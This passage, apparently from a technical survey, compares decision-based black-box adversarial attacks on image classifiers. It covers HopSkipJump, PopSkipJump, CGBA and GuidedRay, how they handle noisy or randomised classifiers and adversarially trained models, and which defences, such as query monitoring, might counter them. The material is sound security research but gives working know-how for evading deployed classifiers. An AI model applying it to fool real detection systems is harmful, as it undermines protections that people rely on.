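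How quickly the distance falls is a better test because it doesn't depend on r. Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, the formula predicts that the L2 distance falls by a factor of 2.0, but the measured factor is 3.2. The measured curve is steeper and happens to meet the predicted one near 20,000 queries, so the agreement there doesn't confirm the formula.

The results in the L-infinity column support the same conclusion. The attack uses the same kind of estimate, yet at 20,000 queries the reported distance is still 2.7 times the predicted distance.

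HopSkipJump gives a similar result. On the flat boundary of the running example, the formula predicts that it reaches 2.9, 1.2 and 0.6 at the three budgets. Chen and colleagues' medians are 3.4, 1.9 and 1.4 times as large, and Rahmati and colleagues' are 5.0, 3.3 and 3.0 times as large. The formula therefore helps explain why these attacks need thousands of queries and helps compare two ways of making an estimate, but it isn't accurate enough to predict a distance to better than a factor of about four. It is least reliable at small budgets, where the attack measures the normal far from the original image.

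### Reruns on newer networks

In 2026, Khine and colleagues reran Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump, CGBA and CGBA-H alongside their own attack, Latent Geometric Chords, on networks that included a vision transformer. They measured L2 distance and the structural similarity between the original and adversarial images, which is 1 for identical images. The table gives average similarities for untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

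| Attack | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, 10,000 | Transformer, 1,000 | Transformer, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.463 | 0.940 | 0.428 | 0.957 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.546 | 0.936 | 0.556 | 0.940 |
| CGBA | 0.682 | 0.892 | 0.827 | 0.993 |
| Latent Geometric Chords | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.956 | 0.996 |

The best attack on the transformer depends on the measure. Latent Geometric Chords fell behind CGBA in L2 distance after about 2,500 queries, but it was ahead in structural similarity at every budget, although only by 0.003 at the largest. Its decoder produces changes that resemble parts of real images, and the similarity score penalises those less than noise with the same L2 norm.

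On the transformer, CGBA outperformed HopSkipJump at every query budget by both measures. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump overtook CGBA in similarity between 2,500 and 5,000 queries. The transformer may be more sensitive to the low frequencies that CGBA searches, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the two attacks also search along different paths. Khine and colleagues' CGBA figures on ResNet-50 may also understate the attack's performance, as their CGBA-H figures probably do.

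In untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump had a higher similarity than Sign-OPT on all four ImageNet networks after 1,000 queries, but a lower one on all four after 10,000. In targeted attacks, HopSkipJump was well ahead at 10,000 queries, with a similarity of 0.847 on the transformer compared with 0.545 for Sign-OPT.

Newer attacks haven't improved much on HopSkipJump in targeted L-infinity attacks on ImageNet, judging by the experiments in *GuidedRay* (2026). The team attacked 1,000 images on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and counted an attack as successful if no value changed by more than 0.2, or 51 pixel levels, which is easily visible. The baselines include Tangent Attack, a newer geometric attack called Bounce, and RayS, which flips the signs of blocks of pixels. These are the success rates:

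| Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bounce | 12.8% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 29.0% |
| Tangent Attack | 14.7% | 16.7% | 27.1% | 33.3% |
| HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |

HopSkipJump, from 2019, was the best of the five older attacks at three of the four query counts. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, the newer attacks GuidedRay and Bounce succeeded on 81.0% and 69.5% of images after 5,000 queries, compared with 51.8% for HopSkipJump.

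The rerun of HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 came close to the original result. Chen and colleagues reported a median targeted L-infinity distance of 0.028 after 5,000 queries, and the rerun found 51.8% of images within 0.03. This agreement is more impressive because the two teams used residual networks of different depths. The large disagreements between HopSkipJump results are for untargeted L2 attacks on ImageNet.

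*GuidedRay* also reports the number of queries per successful attack, which can make a weak attack look efficient because it succeeds only on the easy images. On CIFAR-10, RayS and GuidedRay both needed a median of about 1,300 queries, but RayS succeeded on only 38.9% of the images.

The attacker's starting images can matter more than the choice of attack. In the ImageNet table, every attack except RayS received one image of the target class. With three such images, GuidedRay's success rate after 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 57.9%, and with thirty it reached 77.4%. With one image each, GuidedRay led HopSkipJump by less than five percentage points. The team didn't give the other attacks extra images, so it is unknown how much HopSkipJump would gain from a choice of thirty starting points.

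## What happens when the classifier's answers are random or the model is hardened?

The attacks described so far are designed for models that return the same label each time they receive the same image, but some systems don't. A noisy channel may corrupt the label, a service may pass each request to one of several models, and some defences deliberately add randomness to the image or the network. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced one label in twenty with a random one, HopSkipJump's median distance on MNIST rose to 3.6 times its noise-free value.

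### One wrong answer in a binary search

Binary search can't recover from a wrong answer, because it never returns to the half of the segment it has discarded. Suppose the segment from the original image to an adversarial one is 40 long and crosses the boundary at 12. The first query, at 20, is on the adversarial side. If the model wrongly returns the original label, the attacker keeps the stretch from 20 to 40 and discards the half that contains the crossing. Every remaining image is adversarial, so the search converges to 20, which is 8 too far out. If the crossing is at 28 and the first answer is wrong, the search also ends at 20, but the image there still has its original label.

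If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a search of 26 queries, HopSkipJump's usual number on ImageNet, is free of mistakes only 6.5% of the time (0.9²⁶).

Late mistakes can also ruin a round. An error in the tenth answer typically leaves the boundary point about 1/2,000 of the segment away from the crossing. In the running example, the segment meets the boundary at a very shallow angle, so the point's depth is only about 0.000002 of the distance D to the original. But HopSkipJump's probes are D/d long, and each typically moves less than a hundredth of that depth along the normal. They all land on the same side of the boundary, so their labels differ only because of random errors.

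### Random answers and the estimated normal

Averaging over many probes is more forgiving. If each yes-or-no answer is wrong with probability ε, the errors cancel part of the signal along the normal and leave a fraction 1 − 2ε of it. The random sideways part stays the same length. The cosine for a flat boundary becomes

cosine ≈ 1/√(1 + πd/(2B(1 − 2ε)²))

With 1,000 probes on a 224 × 224 colour image and a 10% error rate, the cosine falls from 0.065 to 0.052. The attacker can restore it with 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many probes.

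An attacker can try to reduce errors in the binary search by submitting each image three times and taking the majority answer. The table gives the chance that a 26-query search still contains at least one wrong answer.

| Error rate per answer | Search with single queries | Search with majority of three | Probes needed for the same cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 17% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 94% | 52% | 1.6 times |
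| 20% | 99.7% | 94% | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 25 times |

Majority voting triples the number of queries in the search, and the search still fails half the time at a 10% error rate. It is also a poor way to use probes, because three different probes improve the squared cosine more than twice as much as one probe submitted three times.

### How PopSkipJump finds the boundary

PopSkipJump, by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, keeps HopSkipJump's loop but replaces the binary search and adjusts the number of probes to the noise. Let w be the position on the segment, from 0 at the adversarial end to 1 at the original image. The attack assumes that the model returns the original label with probability

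p(w) = ε + (1 − 2ε)/(1 + e^(−4s(w − z)))

This is an S-shaped curve with three unknowns. The boundary is at z, where the probability is one half. The steepness s determines how quickly the probability changes, and ε is the error rate far from the boundary. A deterministic classifier has ε = 0 and infinite s. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the real probabilities for one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 image and found this shape at several stages of the attack. They report similar plots for almost all the other images they checked.

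The attacker starts with equal weight on every combination of z, s and ε in a grid, then updates the weights with Bayes' rule after each answer. If the error rate is known to be 10% and the boundary is sharp, an "adversarial" answer at the midpoint makes the half nearer the original nine times as likely as the other half to contain the crossing. The other half keeps some weight, so later answers can correct a mistake. Each time, the attacker queries the position whose answer should reveal the most about z, s and ε, measured by mutual information.

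In principle, this takes far fewer queries than majority voting. An answer with a 10% error rate yields at most 0.53 bits, so locating the boundary as precisely as 26 error-free halvings would takes at least 49 queries, compared with 78 for majority voting.

Every ten queries, the attacker also recalculates how many probes the next normal estimate will need. The estimate needs fewer probes when the boundary point is better centred. The search stops once ten more queries change the required number of probes by ten or less.

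PopSkipJump omits HopSkipJump's test of whether a step has stayed on the adversarial side, because a reliable test takes many queries when answers are random. The test is unnecessary because the new search can estimate a crossing that lies outside the segment. The attacker also extends the segment's far end by 50% so the search can sample both sides of the boundary.

### How many probes, and how long?

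The rule for the number of probes starts from the cosine that HopSkipJump would reach on a deterministic classifier with its usual batch. Call this cosine C. The attacker then needs

n = C²(d − 1)/(α²(1 − C²))

probes, where α is the average signal from one probe along the normal, in units of the probe's typical movement in that direction. On a sharp boundary α is √(2/π), or 0.80, and random flips multiply it by 1 − 2ε.

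If the answers change gradually across the boundary, α also depends on the probing radius. Let W be the width of the transition, and b the typical distance a probe moves along the normal. When b is much smaller than W, a probe barely changes the probabilities, and α falls to about 2b/W. Halving the radius then requires four times as many probes. The formula gives these costs for a boundary point at the centre of the transition, compared with a sharp boundary:

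| Probe's typical movement along the normal | Probes needed |
|---|---|
| Equal to the transition width | 1.1 times |
| One tenth of it | 16 times |
| One hundredth of it | 1,600 times |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that if a deep network samples its label from its own class probabilities, the transition is typically about as wide as the distance D to the original image. PopSkipJump's radius of √d·D/100 moves a probe about D/100 along the normal, which is the case in the last row of the table. HopSkipJump's original radius would move a probe only D/22,000 on MNIST, and the same formula gives a factor of nearly 80 million. The attack therefore needs the longer radius, although curvature limits how far an attacker can raise it.

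The exact number of probes matters less. On deterministic networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HopSkipJump's batch sizes by factors from one to five and found no clear difference in distance for the same total number of queries. They concluded that their sample-size formulas are not essential to the attack's success.

### What noise costs the attacker

When the classifier's answers are random, an attack may return an image just short of the boundary, which makes distances harder to compare. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore measured the distance from the original image to the point where the line from it through the returned image crosses the boundary. They found that point using the model's true probabilities, which they used only for evaluation. They attacked 500 MNIST digits and replaced the model's label with a random other class 0%, 5% or 10% of the time. Their paper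 reports the distances on two scales that differ by a factor of 100, so the table gives them relative to PopSkipJump without noise.

| Attack | Distance, no noise | Distance, 5% | Distance, 10% | Median queries at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 17,931 |
| HopSkipJump | 1.0 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 13,108 |
| HopSkipJump, majority of three | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 40,813 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.8 | 26 | 26 | 27,551 |
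| Boundary Attack, majority of three | 0.8 | 26 | 27 | 82,677 |

Without noise, PopSkipJump needed 14,270 queries, 11% more than HopSkipJump. Replacing 5% or 10% of the labels raised its count by about 25%. On the adversarial side, a replaced label gives a wrong yes-or-no answer only if it is the original class, which is one of nine possible replacements, so 10% replacement corresponds to an ε of about 5.6% averaged over both sides. The formula for the normal then predicts 27% more probes at 10% replacement, close to the reported overhead, but only 12% more at 5%, about half the reported figure.

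Boundary Attack fails because it moves whenever a label is adversarial. One false answer can therefore carry it across the boundary, where nearly all later steps are rejected. When 5% of answers are replaced, a majority vote over three answers is still wrong 0.7% of the time on the original's side of the boundary, which leaves dozens of false moves among 27,500 decisions.

Label replacement is a mild test, because the boundary itself stays sharp. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested four kinds of randomness that change the model's answers gradually:

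- sampling the label from the class probabilities, with a temperature that controls how random the draw is
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network
- Gaussian noise on every input
- random cropping and resizing of the image

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump reached nearly the same distance after 32 rounds for every noise model and noise level. HopSkipJump with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries to match it. Much of that difference came from HopSkipJump's short probes, and it shrank greatly when HopSkipJump used the longer radius.

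Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that randomised defences add almost no robustness against decision-based attacks. This is right about the distance an attacker eventually reaches, but at high noise levels the attack may take a million queries. Such noise would stop an attacker limited to 1,000 or 10,000 queries, and they acknowledge that feasibility depends heavily on the noise level. They also didn't test images of ImageNet size.

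Random answers should hurt SurFree and Triangle Attack more than attacks that average over probes. SurFree tests six images before it abandons a direction. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, it accepts a useless direction 47% of the time. Triangle Attack tests two images, so it accepts a useless direction 19% of the time. After a false acceptance, the image may no longer be adversarial, and further false answers move it closer to the original. The attacker would then see the distance to the original fall even though the attack was failing.

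### HopSkipJump's tests on defended MNIST models

Before PopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump against three defences on MNIST, with distance limits of 0.3 for L-infinity and 3.0 for L2.

| Defence | Limit | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | L-infinity 0.3 | 1,000 | 86% |
| Defensive distillation | L-infinity 0.3 | 50,000 | 99% |
| Defensive distillation | L2 3.0 | 2,000 | 91% |
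| Region-based classification | L-infinity 0.3 | 2,000 | 82% |
| Region-based classification | L2 3.0 | 2,000 | 93% |
| Adversarial training | L-infinity 0.3 | 50,000 | 11.0% |

Region-based classification draws random points from a small cube around the input, labels each with an ordinary network, and returns the majority label. Far from the boundary the vote is nearly unanimous, but close to it the answer varies from one query to the next. Against this defense, HopSkipJump's convergence was unstable until Chen and colleagues raised the binary search's stopping threshold to 0.01 of the segment, which ends the search before it reaches the zone where most answers are random. HopSkipJump's general rule sets the probing radius to √d times the threshold times D, so a threshold of 0.01 gives exactly the radius that PopSkipJump later adopted.

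With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump performed about as well against this defence as a white-box attack designed for randomised models. It converged slightly more slowly than it did on an ordinary network.

Adversarial training was the only one of the three defenses that resisted the attack well. HopSkipJump had a success rate of 11.0%, and the network kept 87.58% accuracy on the perturbed images. The white-box Basic Iterative Method (BIM) had a success rate of only 7.4%, although it used the exact gradient. This run of BIM therefore missed some adversarial examples within the perturbation limit, which shows that testing with a single white-box attack can overstate a model's robustness.

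### Why hiding the gradient doesn't help

Defensive distillation trains a second network to reproduce the output probabilities of the first. This tends to push the second network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their gradient almost vanishes, which stalls white-box attacks that follow the gradient. A label-only attack needs only a boundary where the network's label changes, and that boundary still exists. Unlike adversarial training, hiding the gradient does not move it.

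Chen and colleagues went further with a model that has no gradient. It sets each pixel to 0 or 1, depending on whether the pixel exceeds a threshold, and passes the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the label. The model's boundary is not smooth. At a boundary point, the label probably depends on the few pixels at the threshold, so the average of the probes would point towards those pixels.

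HopSkipJump's results depended heavily on the threshold. At 0.1, about 96% of its adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. This is unsurprising because an attacker can push every black pixel past 0.1 with a total L2 change of at most 2.8. At 0.5, the median distance took 3,000 queries to fall to 3, and a 99% success rate at that distance took 25,000. Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

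### Adversarially trained ImageNet models

The MNIST results are from 2019 and involve one small adversarially trained network. Khine and colleagues ran a more recent test on the two vision transformers from the earlier comparison of subspaces. The hardened one comes from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models. The table gives median L2 distances after 5,000 queries, half the earlier budget, and adds the Sign-OPT and CGBA attacks.

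| Attack | Untargeted, standard | Untargeted, hardened | Targeted, standard | Targeted, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 6.7 | 6.3 | 31.7 | 65.9 |
| HopSkipJump | 5.9 | 11.0 | 17.8 | 45.7 |
| CGBA | 2.2 | 1.8 | 21.5 | 37.7 |
| CGBA-H | 2.3 | 2.1 | 18.3 | 22.2 |
| Latent Geometric Chords | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10.7 | 18.3 |

On the hardened model, the geometric attacks kept their advantage over HopSkipJump and in most cases increased it. In targeted attacks, CGBA-H's perturbations were about the same size as HopSkipJump's on the standard model and half the size on the hardened one. Its use of a low-frequency subspace probably explains much of this advantage.

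But the subspace can't be the whole explanation. Sign-OPT searches the full space, and its untargeted median barely changed, while HopSkipJump's nearly doubled. If the hardened model's boundary were just further away, Sign-OPT's median should have risen too. One possible cause, which nobody has tested here, is HopSkipJump's very short probes. Adversarial training usually makes a network's output change more slowly with its input, so rounding errors inside the network could determine more of the probes' labels.

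At 1,000 queries, CGBA even did better on the hardened model, with an untargeted median of 4.2 compared with 10.1 on the standard one. For each model, Khine and colleagues chose images that the model classified correctly, so the results for the two models are not based on identical images.

Using the decision boundary's geometry doesn't guarantee an advantage on hardened models. Ma and colleagues found that HopSkipJump outperformed their Tangent Attack in untargeted attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet networks. *GuidedRay*, which searches among sign patterns instead of estimating the boundary's normal, claims a higher targeted L-infinity success rate than the same five older attacks at every budget from 500 to 5,000 queries. Its hardened models were trained with adversarial training or TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness.

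### Defences aimed at boundary probing

Chen and colleagues note that every decision-based attack needs the classifier's answers to queries near the decision boundary. They suggest that limiting such queries, or adding an "unknown" class for uncertain inputs, might make these attacks less effective, but they didn't test either idea.

A defence can randomise the model's answers only near the boundary. Most ordinary images lie further away, so their labels would stay the same. Suppose the model returns a coin flip for any image within a distance h of a flat boundary. Only probes that land outside this band carry information, so the number of probes needed is multiplied by e^(h²/b²), where b is again a probe's typical movement along the normal. This factor is 2.7 if h equals b, 55 if h is twice b, and about 8,000 if h is three times b.

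The band therefore works well against short probes and poorly against long ones. It also moves the closest reliably adversarial image only h further away. The most similar experiment is PopSkipJump's test with labels sampled from the class probabilities, since sampling adds the most randomness where two classes are almost equally likely. The attack still reached the same distance but needed many more queries.

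An "unknown" class replaces the random band with a third label. If an attacker counts "unknown" as a success, the defence makes an untargeted attack easier, because the boundary is now closer to the original. If only a confident wrong label counts, the attacker has to cross the whole band. But the far edge of the band is a sharp boundary with consistent answers, so binary search and normal estimation work there as before. The defender gains the extra distance, and perhaps a harder search, because the confident regions of different classes no longer touch. The drawback is that the model doesn't label genuine but ambiguous images.

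A service can also monitor the sequence of queries instead of individual images. HopSkipJump's first batch contains 100 images that differ from one another by far less than a pixel level, which few ordinary customers would submit. Chen and colleagues point out that a system may treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud, which would filter out attacks that need many queries. The service has to record recent inputs and set its threshold high enough to tolerate customers who legitimately submit near-duplicates, such as successive video frames. Detection also leaves the model itself as vulnerable as before, including to adversarial images built on a substitute model, which may need only one query.
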